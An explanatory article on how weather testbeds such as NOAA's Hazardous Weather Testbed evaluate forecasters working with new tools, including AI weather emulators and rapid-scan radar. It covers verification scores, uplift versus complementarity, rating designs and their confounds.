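# Testbed methods for evaluating human and AI decision teams before deployment

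## What a weather testbed is and what it has to find out

A weather testbed is a facility or programme in which working forecasters try new tools under near-operational conditions before a weather service adopts them. The tools range from radar displays to machine-learning models that predict thunderstorms. Weather services run testbeds because accuracy on past data is a poor guide to whether a tool will improve forecasts. Forecasters may ignore an accurate model, receive its output too late or trust it on days when it is wrong. Hospitals and software companies face the same problem when they give their staff an AI system.

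*Subjective Verification of Numerical Models as a Component of a Broader Interaction* (Kain, Baldwin and colleagues, 2003) describes an early comparison of two versions of the Eta model, a weather model then in routine use in the United States. The experimental version differed mainly in how it represented thunderstorms, and forecasters liked it, partly because its rain maps looked more like real radar images. Yet the routine version often did better on the equitable threat score, a standard measure of how far forecast rain overlaps with observed rain, even on days when forecasters preferred the experimental version. Smooth forecasts do better on that score than sharply detailed ones.

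The same study gives some reason to doubt that the forecasters were right and the score was wrong. On 1 May 2001 a team of forecasters and modellers had to predict whether storms would form along the southern part of a cold front by mid-afternoon. Both runs of the experimental version showed storms there, and both runs of the routine version showed none. The team gave the routine runs 8 and 7 out of 10 for confidence, and the experimental runs 6 each. Storms then formed near Sioux City, Iowa, and the next day the team rated the experimental runs 9 and 7 for accuracy. Over the whole seven weeks, the models that earned more confidence on average also performed better on average. But confidence in an individual forecast was almost unrelated to its accuracy, so the teams had little basis for choosing which model to follow on a given day.

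A good model may not lead to good decisions, for at least two reasons. The score may not measure what forecasters need, and forecasters may be unable to tell when the model is right. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) uses an older distinction between a forecast's quality and its value. A forecast has quality if it matches what happened. It has value if it benefits someone who has a decision to make, so a high-quality forecast that changes no decision has little value.

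### How a forecaster gets to an outlook or a warning

A forecaster who suspects severe storms begins with observations from ground stations, weather balloons, satellites and radar. The forecaster uses these mainly to establish how moist and unstable the air is, how much the wind changes with height, and whether something such as a front will force the air upwards. The next step is to consult guidance, which is any model output or automated product that the forecaster is free to change or ignore. Forecasters usually have a lot of guidance, and the models often disagree about where and when storms will form.

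Hours or days ahead, forecasters produce an outlook, which is a map of the probability that a hazard will occur near each point in a stated period. In US severe weather outlooks, "near" means within 25 miles, or 40 km (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025 Program Overview and Operations Plan*). A town inside the 10% tornado contour has, in the forecaster's judgement, at least a one in ten chance of a tornado within that distance. Once storms are under way, a local office issues warnings for specific areas, minutes to about an hour before it expects the hazard. At this stage the forecaster mostly watches radar, and each new scan, arriving every few minutes, may change the forecaster's assessment.

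Kain, Janish and colleagues (2003), in *Collaboration between Forecasters and Research Scientists at the NSSL and SPC*, report that national forecasters traditionally relied much more on observations than on model guidance for short-term storm forecasts, because they could not know in advance how far to trust a particular model run. Models have improved enormously since then, but the way forecasters learn to trust them may have changed less. Remes and colleagues held workshops with 50 Norwegian duty forecasters in 2024 and 2025 and found that personal experience on shift was the most important source of knowledge about how good the models were. The forecasters also regarded talking with colleagues as essential. Forecasters have no such experience with a new tool, and one purpose of a testbed is to let them start gaining it before anything depends on the tool.

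### The testbed in Norman

The Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, belongs to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Three NOAA bodies run it. The National Severe Storms Laboratory does research, the Storm Prediction Center issues outlooks for the whole country, and the Norman forecast office of the National Weather Service issues local warnings. According to the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, the directors of the three bodies make up the testbed's board. The testbed room lies between the operations rooms of the Storm Prediction Center and the Norman office, so the people who build a tool work a few steps from the people who would use it.

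The testbed has two main programmes. The Experimental Forecast Program covers outlooks and other forecasts from a few hours to a week ahead, while the Experimental Warning Program covers the last hours and minutes before hazardous weather. A satellite proving ground, which tests products from new weather satellites, overlaps with both.

The arrangement goes back to 1997, when the Storm Prediction Center moved from Kansas City to Norman. The laboratory duplicated the centre's forecasting equipment and data feed in an adjacent room, where researchers could imitate a forecast shift without disrupting a real one. After some field projects and a year with no organised programme, staff there held the first Spring Program in 2000. Each tool on trial had a local "sponsor", a scientist or forecaster who had developed or promoted it and who helped to design its evaluation. Kain and colleagues present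 this as a way to give every contributor a stake in the programme, and no doubt it did, but it also gave a tool's advocates influence over how it was judged. In 2001 the organisers added experimental forecasts, which the teams issued twice a day, and replaced written comments with numerical ratings that they could analyse. The experiment has run every year since 2000 and is the testbed's longest-running one (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*).

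The warning programme grew out of the laboratory's failed attempt, between 2003 and 2005, to test new radar algorithms by having staff try them in individual forecast offices. Calhoun, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *The Experimental Warning Program of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed*, recall that forecasters and researchers found it hard to concentrate on evaluating a product while lives and property were at stake. Outside researchers also could not easily change the software in a working office, and some offices did not allow it. The alternative, proposed in 2005, was to build an imitation office in Norman. Its workstations run the same software as a real office, and researchers can set them up to represent any office in the country. A telephone is used to simulate calls between offices.

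A typical warning experiment brings in three to six forecasters a week for three to five weeks. They train on Monday, work with the new tool from Tuesday to Thursday and discuss it on Friday. Each experiment therefore has 9 to 30 people, which limits how small an effect it can detect. Between 2008 and 2020 the programme hosted 437 forecasters, 61 emergency managers and 38 broadcast meteorologists.

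By 2021 NOAA had 12 testbeds and proving grounds. One of them, the Hydrometeorology Testbed, deals with rain and flooding. The Weather Prediction Center's *ECSA Testbed Operations Plan 2026* (2026) scheduled a week of entirely online sessions for this testbed, starting on 30 March. The NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed's *A Timeline of HWT @ NSSL* also lists testbeds at the European Severe Storms Laboratory and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology that follow the Norman model.

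### Live weather and replayed weather

A testbed can present weather in two ways. In a live test, forecasters work on that day's weather, with data arriving as it would in an office. In simulated real time, also called displaced real time, researchers replay a past event at its original pace and hide everything that came later.

The main advantage of a live test is that it exposes the tool to real conditions, including late data and crowded screens. In 2011 and 2012 the Norman testbed tried a system that combined radar and other data into a three-dimensional picture of each storm. Forecasters said that it added confidence to their warnings. But the picture arrived as little as five minutes late, when a newer radar scan was usually available, and the forecasters gave more weight to the scan. Calhoun and colleagues report that the delay stopped the system's progress towards routine use. A replay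 could easily have missed this problem unless the delay had been built in.

The main drawback of a live test is that nobody can choose the storm or run it again. If one week's forecasters do better with a tool than the next week's do without it, the weather may explain the whole difference. Replay avoids this problem because every forecaster can face the same storm and the researchers decide who gets the tool. However, whoever picks the cases may be tempted to choose dramatic tornado days, which are unrepresentative. Forecasters may also remember a famous event, so the Norman software can put a false date on the data. Neither format reproduces the stakes of real forecasting, because the warnings never reach the public. Deciding how far the results hold in a real office, known as their ecological validity, therefore always takes some judgement.

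Some teams use both formats in turn. The company Earth Networks had an automatic alert for dangerous thunderstorms, driven by lightning data, which it thought could give longer notice than official warnings while catching a similar share of events. In a 2014 test, 18 forecasters each worked alone through six two-hour replays. For each replay they received, at random, radar only, radar with lightning data, or radar with lightning data, storm tracking and the automatic alerts. Performance was similar in all three conditions, though slightly better with radar and plain lightning data, and the alerts proved of limited value. A live test with 31 forecasters in 2015 helped explain why. Several forecasters complained that the alerts cluttered the screen and were wrong too often.

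### Scores for warnings and outlooks

A trial needs scores to show that one set of warnings is better than another. The two most common scores are based on counts of hits (hazards that a warning covered), misses (hazards with no warning), and false alarms (warnings with no hazard). The probability of detection (POD) is the share of hazards that were hits, and the false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings that were false alarms.

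Suppose that a forecaster issues 10 tornado warnings in an afternoon. Six of them each catch one tornado, four catch nothing, and two more tornadoes strike without warning. Then:

POD = hits / (hits + misses) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.40

A trial has to report both POD and the false alarm ratio, because a tool that raises POD may simply have made forecasters quicker to warn. A forecaster who warned for every storm would catch nearly every tornado but have a very high false alarm ratio.

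Lead time is the time between the issue of a warning and the start of the hazard. A warning at 16:07 for a tornado that touches down at 16:20 has a lead time of 13 minutes. Mean lead time depends on whether misses are included. If the six hits in the example had a mean lead time of 12 minutes, the mean over all eight tornadoes is 9 minutes when the two misses count as zero. Both means are legitimate, but a comparison that mixes them is invalid.

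Outlooks need a different measure, because a 10% probability is neither right nor wrong on a single day. Reliability is how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies. Over many outlooks, a hazard should occur near about 10% of the points that had a 10% forecast. A forecaster who gave every point its long-term average probability every day would be almost perfectly reliable but useless, so the probabilities must also separate dangerous days and places from quiet ones.

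Counting hits and misses can also be unfair to a detailed forecast. If a model predicts the right kind of storm in slightly the wrong place, a strict point-by-point comparison records a false alarm where the storm was predicted and a miss where it occurred. A less detailed model that shows no storm gets only the miss. Remes and colleagues point to this "double penalty" as one reason summary scores can mislead.

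### Uplift and complementarity

Scores like these can answer two different questions about a person who works with an AI system. Uplift is the performance of people with the system minus that of comparable people without it. Complementarity is the amount by which the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. If T is the score of the team, H that of the human alone and A that of the AI alone, with higher scores better, then:

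uplift = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, A)

Imagine that forecasters judge 70 storms out of 100 correctly on their own and 78 with an AI system. The uplift is 8. If the AI alone gets 74 right, complementarity is 4, and the pair is better than either member. If the AI alone gets 85 right, complementarity is −7: the forecasters have improved, but they have also thrown away correct answers that the AI would have given without them. A trial that never scored the AI alone would report an uplift of 8 in both cases and could not tell them apart. (Whether people follow the advice at the right moments is a further question, with measures of its own.)

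Most experiments don't score the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, and in those the teams averaged 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. The results vary a great deal between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone may not be typical, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular forecast office. Measuring only uplift, the gain over people alone, is still a concern, because the gain was large where the AI alone was stronger than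 the people, which is also where the team has most to lose by overruling it.

Earlier studies had the same limitation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that in those studies, explanations from an AI made teams more accurate only when the AI would have done better by itself.

Positive complementarity does occur. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock in which people who worked with a language model averaged 0.5338 on the performance measure. This was about 10% higher than the better of the human-only and AI-only benchmarks, which averaged 0.4842. The "human-only" group also had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, so the result concerns what the language model added for people who already had some help.

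In a weather testbed, the AI-alone score is sometimes easy to get and sometimes impossible. The Earth Networks alerts were finished products, so their hits and false alarms could have been counted without a forecaster. A map of lightning flashes issues no warnings until a person interprets it, so a trial of the map can measure only uplift. Many machine-learning tools fall in between because they produce probabilities, and researchers must first choose the threshold at which a probability counts as a warning. They must also hold the AI to the same deadline and area as the forecaster, or the subtraction compares scores from two different tasks.

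## Rating AI weather models in live conditions: the Spring Forecasting Experiment

The Spring Forecasting Experiment in Norman first assessed AI emulators of global weather models in 2024. A conventional weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. An emulator is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather to predict the next state directly, and it can produce a global forecast in seconds or minutes. Several emulators already beat the best physics model on standard error scores, but forecasters had hardly tried them in daily work. The organisers asked participants to rate the emulators' forecasts out of 10, alongside those of conventional models. Participants gave these ratings once they knew what the weather had done, and most of the ratings do not measure whether a forecast helped anyone predict the weather better.

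### A day in the 2025 experiment

The 2025 experiment ran from 28 April to 30 May, with some participants in Norman and others online. According to the plan by Clark and colleagues, a normal day began at 8:30 with half an hour on the previous day's storms. From 9:00 to 10:30 the participants split into three groups, each rating a different set of forecasts for those storms. After a short tutorial, everyone filled in the survey alone before discussing it with the group, which matters because a confident colleague can easily sway a rating.

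At 11:00 the participants began new forecasts with a weather briefing, then spent 75 minutes in groups drawing joint outlooks. One group covered the rest of that day, and others covered the following three days. For every day but the last, they drew separate probability maps for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind, and marked where they expected unusually intense events. The groups could consult any of the routine or experimental guidance.

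In the afternoon participants worked alone, mainly with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), an experimental set of 18 storm forecasts that reach up to six hours ahead. WoFS starts a new set every half hour and covers a square 900 km across, which the organisers place each day where they expect severe weather. From 2:15 each participant in Norman spent an hour writing a short bulletin on how the threat would develop over the next few hours. They then had 45 minutes to update the morning's outlook for the same day. Online participants wrote similar bulletins and tried a new display for WoFS. The next morning participants rated the outlooks along with the models.

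### Common settings for contributed models

Many of the models come from different laboratories, so they are hard to compare fairly. If one laboratory's storm model beats another's, the cause may be its physics, starting data, level of detail or the way its maps are drawn. To limit these differences, the organisers use the Community Leveraged Unified Ensemble, a pool of forecasts whose contributors agree on as many settings as possible. In 2025 it had 23 members from NOAA laboratories, NASA and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Each member supplied at least 49 types of output every hour on the same 3 km grid.

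With most settings fixed, a contributor can vary one thing at a time. The National Severe Storms Laboratory supplied three versions of one model, here called A, B and C. A and B started from the same data but used different cloud schemes, which represent the droplets and ice inside clouds, so any consistent difference between their forecasts must come from the cloud scheme. B and C shared a cloud scheme but took their starting data from different systems. Another pair of models differed only in grid spacing, 3 km versus 3.5 km, to test whether the coarser version, which needs less computing, was good enough.

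The method works less well for comparing models from different agencies. NASA's entry had its own grid spacing, physics and starting data, so if it got a low rating, evaluators could not tell which of these was the cause.

### Global emulators at seven days

The organisers applied the same idea to the global emulators, which were not part of this pool, by giving several of them the same starting data. One set started from the analysis (the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere) behind the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, and the other from the analysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The emulators were Google's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS, plus a version of GraphCast that a NOAA centre had trained further on US data.

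Participants rated the forecasts for the seventh day ahead. Nobody can predict where an individual thunderstorm will form a week in advance, so participants mainly judged the pattern of winds and pressure about 5.5 km up, which helps determine where storms can form. They did not know which model they were rating, because the web page hid the names. *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues) reports the results as a ranking, without mean scores.

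| Starting data | Emulators | Top emulator | Against the physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | GraphCast (two versions), Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Pangu-Weather | All except Aurora scored above the GFS |
| ECMWF | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora, AIFS | AIFS | Most scored about the same as ECMWF's model |

Aurora's forecasts were much smoother than the others and often had very weak winds. Participants also compared two versions of GraphCast, one run from each set of starting data, and found that the ECMWF version placed the main weather systems better. This comparison is slightly flawed because the organisers checked each version against the analysis of the centre that supplied its starting data, instead of checking both against the same analysis. The effect is probably minor, since two analyses of the same moment usually differ far less than a seven-day forecast differs from either.

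The 2025 results appear to reverse those from 2024. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024 Preliminary Findings and Results* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean score of 6.5 out of 10 for the GFS, ahead of GraphCast at 5.8, Pangu-Weather at 5.4 and FourCastNet, an emulator from the chip company NVIDIA, at 5.1. Only GraphCast's score did not differ significantly from that of the GFS. GraphCast did significantly worse on rainfall because its rain areas were too broad and smooth and missed the heavy falls.

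Differences in weather or blinding could also explain why the emulators appeared to overtake the GFS within a year. In 2024 participants became more critical of the emulators in the second half of the experiment, when the weather systems over North America grew weaker and subtler, so a spring with a different mix of weather could produce a different ranking. The 2024 organisers hid the names in several comparisons of physics models and shuffled the positions on the screen every day, but they do not mention either precaution in their account of the emulator comparison.

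Mean scores are even less comparable between years. One machine-learning system for predicting severe storms four days ahead rose from 4.84 in 2023 to 6.05 in 2024, although its developers had not changed its design. The organisers attributed the rise to strong, well-defined weather systems that made the spring of 2024 easier to forecast. Ratings are therefore best used to compare models that the same people rated on the same days.

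### Smooth forecasts and the choice of score

The complaint about smoothness is a good reason to have people look at forecasts. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a proposed set of standard tests for AI weather models, points out that the usual error scores favour smooth fields, as the rain score did in the Eta comparison. A forecaster looking at the map will notice when a sharp feature is missing.

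More careful scoring also leaves it unclear whether AI or physics models forecast extremes better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with ECMWF's physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics model tended to do best on scores that counted only the occasions when a record fell, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. This was because the AI models predicted records too rarely and mostly lost points for misses, while the physics model predicted them more often and mostly lost points for false alarms.

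Human raters also have to weigh false alarms against missed storms, but without a formula. When the 2024 participants compared sets of storm forecasts, some sets had smaller, more concentrated danger areas, which meant fewer false alarms but also some missed storms at the edges. Clark and colleagues found in the discussions that people's ratings often depended on which of the two errors they minded more, a disagreement that an average rating doesn't show.

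Even so, ratings and objective scores often agree. In a blinded comparison of five physics models in 2024, participants rated the model then in routine use highest, at 6.7, and one from a NOAA laboratory lowest, at 4.9. These two models also had the best and worst objective scores. Participants could also explain what was wrong with the routine model's intended replacement, which they rated 5.5. It kept producing weak, spurious rain where it should have produced thunderstorms. The organisers identified a newly added scheme for representing storms as the probable cause.

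Some weather services collect only this kind of comment. Forecasters at Germany's weather service compared its new emulator, AICON, with other models almost every day while it was being prepared for routine use. They found it very similar in quality to the existing physics model, though it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme cases. According to *AICON* (2026), the comparisons were meant to familiarize forecasters with the model and gather their feedback, and the service used no quantitative measures. Feedback alone may be enough to find faults, but it gives outsiders little they can check.

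### An AI ensemble and fast storm forecasts

The 2025 plan also included WeatherNext Gen, a Google DeepMind system that produces 64 different global forecasts at once. Participants were to compare the average and spread of these forecasts with those of the US and European physics-based ensembles. The spread should be wide when the weather is hard to predict and narrow when it is easy to predict. The spread is difficult to rate by eye because one day's weather is not enough to tell whether it was right, as with the probabilities in an outlook.

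Developers at the National Severe Storms Laboratory and a partner institute trained WoFSCast, an emulator of WoFS, on three years of WoFS forecasts. It can produce 18 six-hour forecasts in under two minutes on one graphics processor. In objective checks, it was about as accurate as WoFS. It still needs WoFS to supply its starting data and the conditions at the edges of its map, so it speeds up only part of the process. In the 2025 experiment, participants were to judge forecasts of radar echoes from both systems side by side the next morning.

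The main attraction of WoFSCast is speed, which NOAA's *WoFSCast* presents as a route to earlier warnings and to sets of hundreds of forecasts. A next-day rating doesn't account for speed, because both forecasts have long since arrived by then. If the two systems were rated equally, a forecaster with a storm approaching might still have good reason to prefer the faster one.

In 2026 participants rated WoFSCast alongside StormScope, an NVIDIA model that learns directly from satellite, radar and lightning observations. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that StormScope received a median rating of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations and that participants clearly preferred it to WoFSCast. Most of the paper's authors work for NVIDIA, and one of the others, Adam Clark, is an organiser of the experiment. The evidence is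 also weaker than 111 evaluations would suggest, because ratings of the same storm by several people are not independent tests. If participants rated forecasts on four mornings a week, as in 2025, the evaluations covered only about 20 days of weather.

Participants did not rate StormScope against WoFS itself, so the case that forecasters would prefer it to WoFS relies on WoFSCast being a fair stand-in. A direct comparison of accuracy on 929 WoFS forecasts from 2025 provides stronger evidence. Half an hour ahead, StormScope correctly predicted 75% of moderate to heavy radar echoes and WoFS 47%, with false alarm ratios of 25% and 45% respectively. The advantage shrank at longer lead times and was mostly gone by three hours. StormScope predicts radar echoes and lightning but does not directly predict hail size or gust strength, so a forecaster would still have to infer the hazards that warnings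 cover.

### The StormNet ranking

The weather company OpenSnow says its AI model StormNet came first in the 2026 experiment at predicting severe storms three to seven days ahead. It also says that StormNet led in every week and at all five lead times, and that the participants did not know which model they were rating.

The organisers' published material does not confirm this. NOAA (2026) lists a talk by Clark on the experiment's AI results at a workshop on 25 August, but the listing contains no scores or rankings. For now, OpenSnow is the only source for the claim. It is probably true, since the company names an organiser at the Storm Prediction Center as a contact and a false claim would be easy to expose. However, its description of the raters as "hundreds of expert human forecasters" may be exaggerated. The 2024 experiment had just over 160 participants, including researchers, model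 developers and graduate students.

Ranking first also means little if the lead is small. On the same task in 2024, the two best systems scored 6.46 and 6.39 at three days, a difference that was not statistically significant. At seven days they scored 4.97 and 4.44, and that difference was significant.

OpenSnow lists Google DeepMind among the rivals it beat, but the comparison is indirect. DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 predicts general weather, and someone had to convert its output into storm probabilities before participants could rate it, so a low score might reflect a poor conversion. NCAR's entry similarly used one AI system to predict the weather and another to turn the result into a probability of severe storms of any kind (Snider, 2026, *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI*). StormNet differs from its rivals most in that it can give separate probabilities for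 tornadoes, hail and wind. OpenSnow merged these into one to enter the same contest, so the ranking doesn't measure that feature.

### What a rating leaves out

In the 2024 survey, participants rated storm forecasts from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good) for "the quality of guidance for severe weather forecasting", with the observed storms on the screen. They had to judge each forecast on its own merits instead of ranking them, so two equally good forecasts could get the same score.

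Rating a model in hindsight is easier than the forecaster's task, which is to decide at 11:00 in the morning whether to believe it. The 2001 experiment suggested that people are poor at this for individual forecasts. The rating covers only the product and none of the decisions people make with it, so it would be the same whether forecasters believed the right forecasts or the wrong ones.

A rating is most like a score for the AI alone, but it is based on a person's judgement instead of a count of hits and misses. It doesn't score the forecasters, so even a large number of these ratings can't provide an estimate of uplift.

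Ratings also depend on how a model's output is processed before participants see it. In 2024, participants repeatedly found the danger areas in one set of storm forecasts too weak. Late in the experiment, the organisers discovered that they had calculated the forecasts' probabilities with the wrong reference climate. The participants had judged the maps correctly, but the maps misrepresented the model, so the organisers warned developers not to base decisions on those ratings.

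Blinding only stops people from favouring a model because of its reputation or because they built it. It cannot work perfectly when a model has a recognisable style. Anyone who had rated Aurora's unusually smooth maps for a few mornings could probably pick them out, and a developer may recognise a familiar model at once.

### Morning outlooks and afternoon updates

The experiment comes closer to measuring decisions when participants rate the outlooks that people drew. In one of these comparisons, a group draws an outlook before lunch, individuals update it in the afternoon with WoFS, and participants rate both versions the next day. In 2025 the updates came from a working forecaster and from the combined forecasts of participants who were not forecasters. Higher ratings for the updates would seem to show that WoFS helped.

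Several other things also changed between the two versions. The morning group finished at 12:30 and the individuals at 4:00, so the individuals had three and a half more hours of radar, satellite and ground observations. On many days storms had already formed by then, and forecasters could see where they were. Other models had also produced newer forecasts. Even without WoFS, a forecaster would be expected to improve on the morning outlook.

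The two outlooks also covered different periods. The morning outlook ran from 1:00 in the afternoon until 7:00 the next morning, while the update began at 4:00 in the afternoon, so errors about storms in the first three hours could not count against it. Finally, a group drew the morning outlook, while an individual might have drawn the update. This could work against WoFS, since a group's combined judgement is often better than a typical member's.

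Suppose that the morning outlooks averaged 6.0 and the updates 7.0. The gain of 1.0 combines the effects of WoFS, the newer observations and the other changes, and the two scores alone cannot separate them. Now suppose that similar forecasters had also updated the outlook that afternoon with everything except WoFS, and had averaged 6.7. WoFS would then account for 7.0 − 6.7 = 0.3 of the gain, and the newer observations and other changes for the remaining 0.7. The testbed's experiments in 2021 and 2022 did include a comparison group without the new guidance.

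The simpler design is adequate for some purposes. According to the 2025 plan, the question behind it is how the skill of outlooks changes with lead time, and comparing earlier and later outlooks can help answer that. But one of the organisers' goals for 2024 was to test the usefulness of WoFS for afternoon updates, and the missing group matters for that test.

In 2024, the organisers left the first three outlook comparisons out of their results because too few people had responded. The morning-and-afternoon comparison was probably one of them, as it was second on the list in 2025 and in the 2023 report by the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed (2023). The same report has detailed ratings for dozens of models.

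## Replaying past storms: the phased array radar experiments

Replaying past storms makes it easy to include a comparison group, which the Spring Forecasting Experiment's WoFS updates often lacked. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers in Norman ran four replay experiments to test whether forecasters issue better warnings when their radar updates more often. The researchers scored the forecasters' warnings instead of asking for ratings of a product, and they designed each experiment to fix weaknesses in the one before. The experiments involved no AI, but anyone who tests an AI system is likely to run into the same weaknesses.

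The dish radars routinely used in the United States turn mechanically and take four to six minutes to scan a storm from bottom to top. A phased array radar steers its beam electronically from a flat panel, and the one in Norman could scan a 90-degree sector in about a minute. Weak tornadoes may last only a few minutes, so a dish radar can miss much of their development. Faster data could also do harm if forecasters fall behind or react to brief, meaningless changes.

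To compare speeds fairly, the researchers made the slow data by removing scans from the phased array recordings. If they had used a real dish radar for the slow condition, differences in the warnings might have come from other differences between the radars.

### 2010: six pairs and one event

*Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions*, by Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus, describes the first experiment. Twelve forecasters worked in pairs on a radar recording from August 2007, when Tropical Storm Erin was affecting Oklahoma. The radar showed two rotating storms. The northern one produced a tornado that lasted about three minutes and was rated EF1, the second-lowest of six levels on the tornado damage scale. Three pairs received a new scan every 43 seconds, and the other three every 4.5 minutes. Partners had to agree on each warning, so the researchers could record their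 reasoning as they discussed it.

Two of the fast pairs issued tornado warnings with lead times of 18.6 and 11.5 minutes. The third issued one about three minutes after the tornado began, when it had probably ended. The slow pairs had lead times of 4.6, 0 and 0 minutes. However, the fast pairs also issued two warnings for the southern storm, which produced no severe weather, while the slow pairs had no false alarms.

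Other differences between the pairs could explain much of this. One slow pair decided to warn early but spent about six minutes struggling with unfamiliar software, then gave up when the rotation seemed to weaken. Without the software trouble, they would probably have had a lead time of about six minutes. Another pair did not notice that the storms were in tropical air, where weak rotation can be enough for a tornado, until they had already written their forecast. The slow pair with the 4.6-minute lead time warned partly because they feared a tornado might form between scans. They may have feared this more because they knew the other pair was getting faster data.

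With only three pairs in each group, the experiment could not separate the radar's effect from these differences. The forecasters also expected severe weather, because simulations rarely feature uneventful days. Heinselman and colleagues recommended that later trials use more varied events, include some without severe weather, and tell participants that any case might have none.

### 2012: more events but no control group

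The second experiment followed most of this advice. Twelve forecasters each worked alone on four events, two with tornadoes and two without, using the standard warning software. Before each event they watched a recorded weather briefing that gave them all the same knowledge of the surrounding air, so that one forecaster would not overlook something basic that another had noticed. The order of the events changed from week to week, so that practice or tiredness would not always affect the same event.

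All 12 forecasters received radar updates about every minute. Their median lead time for tornado warnings was 20 minutes, according to *Tornado Warning Decisions Using Phased-Array Radar Data*. Probability of detection ranged from 0.75 to 1.0 across forecasters, and the false alarm ratio ranged from 0 to 0.5. Less experienced forecasters did about as well as more experienced ones.

The experiment had no control group, so the researchers compared these lead times with official records for similarly weak tornadoes. Published accounts of those records disagree. *Tornado Warning Decisions Using Phased-Array Radar Data* reports that 20 minutes was 6.5 minutes above the median for the forecasters' own offices and 9 minutes above the median for their regions, which implies medians of 13.5 and 11 minutes. A later paper by Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues, *Forecaster Performance and Workload*, gives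 these medians as 7 and 8 minutes. The higher figures are probably right, because they come from the experiment's main paper and Bowden and Heinselman's *A Qualitative Analysis of NWS Forecasters’ Use of Phased-Array Radar Data* also gives 11 minutes for the regions. The apparent gain was therefore probably 6.5 to 9 minutes, rather than the 12 or 13 minutes implied by the lower figures.

Even the correct baseline is a poor substitute for a control group, because the official records come from real shifts, when forecasters may have several storms to watch and many distractions. In the replays, forecasters had little to do except watch for severe weather, and the researchers had chosen storms that were close to the radar and had a long enough run of data before any tornado. Forecasters with slow updates might also have beaten their offices' records under these conditions.

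The forecasters also knew what the researchers hoped to find. *Simulated NWS Tornado Warning Decisions Using Rapid-Scan Radar Data* (Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first morning included a presentation on the 2010 experiment and its findings. Forecasters who have just heard that fast updates led to earlier warnings may well warn earlier themselves.

The 2010 and 2012 lead times are not directly comparable either, because the 2012 calculation averages lead time over every minute of a tornado's path. If a forecaster warns 10 minutes before a tornado that lasts 6 minutes, the lead time is 10 minutes at the start of the path and 16 at the end, so the average is 13.

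### 2013: a control group

The third experiment had a control group and covered hail and damaging wind instead of tornadoes. Its twelve forecasters came from only two offices, which reduced the influence of differing local habits. The researchers matched them on experience and knowledge, then randomly assigned six to one-minute updates and six to five-minute updates. Each forecaster worked alone on the same two events.

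The median lead time was 21.5 minutes with fast updates and 17.3 minutes with slow ones, a difference of 4.2 minutes (p = 0.0252). If update speed made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

The fast group did not achieve this simply by warning more readily. Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues, in *The Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment 2013*, report better average scores for the fast group on both POD and the false alarm ratio:

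| Event | POD, fast | POD, slow | FAR, fast | FAR, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal hail | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Hail and wind | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

This is much better evidence than the comparison with office records, but it is weaker than the p-value suggests. Each group's lead times came from six people and four reports of hail or wind, and three of those reports were from the same event. A forecaster who is quick to warn tends to have long lead times throughout, and an obvious storm gives everyone a long lead time. If the test treated every lead time as independent, the true p-value is probably higher. Bowden and colleagues called for a larger sample and suggested having each forecaster work at more than one speed.

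### Video-cued recall

Lead times do not show why one forecaster warned and another did not. In 2010 the researchers had to infer much of the forecasters' reasoning from what they saw and heard. From 2012 they used video-cued recall, in which forecasters explain their decisions while watching a recording of their own screen. Forecasters therefore do not have to talk while they work, which could distract them.

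In the 2013 version, the interview had three stages. The forecaster first watched the recording and described what they had seen, thought and done, while a researcher typed a timeline. They then went through the timeline together, and the forecaster corrected it and filled in gaps. Finally, the researcher asked why the forecaster had made each important judgement, what information they had used, what else would have helped and how confident they were. In 2012 the researchers also kept the outcome of each event secret until the interview was over, which limited the effect of hindsight.

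A case from 2013 shows how faster updates could prevent a false alarm. Two forecasters were worried about rotation in the same storm. The one with slow updates saw the rotation tighten and deepen between two scans five minutes apart. She expected it to reach the ground and issued a tornado warning, but no tornado followed. The forecaster with fast updates also saw the rotation move lower and drafted a warning, but she held it back while more scans came in. The rotation faded over the next few minutes, and she never issued it. Bowden and Heinselman note that the two may also have had different attitudes toward issuing warnings, so the radar may not explain the whole difference.

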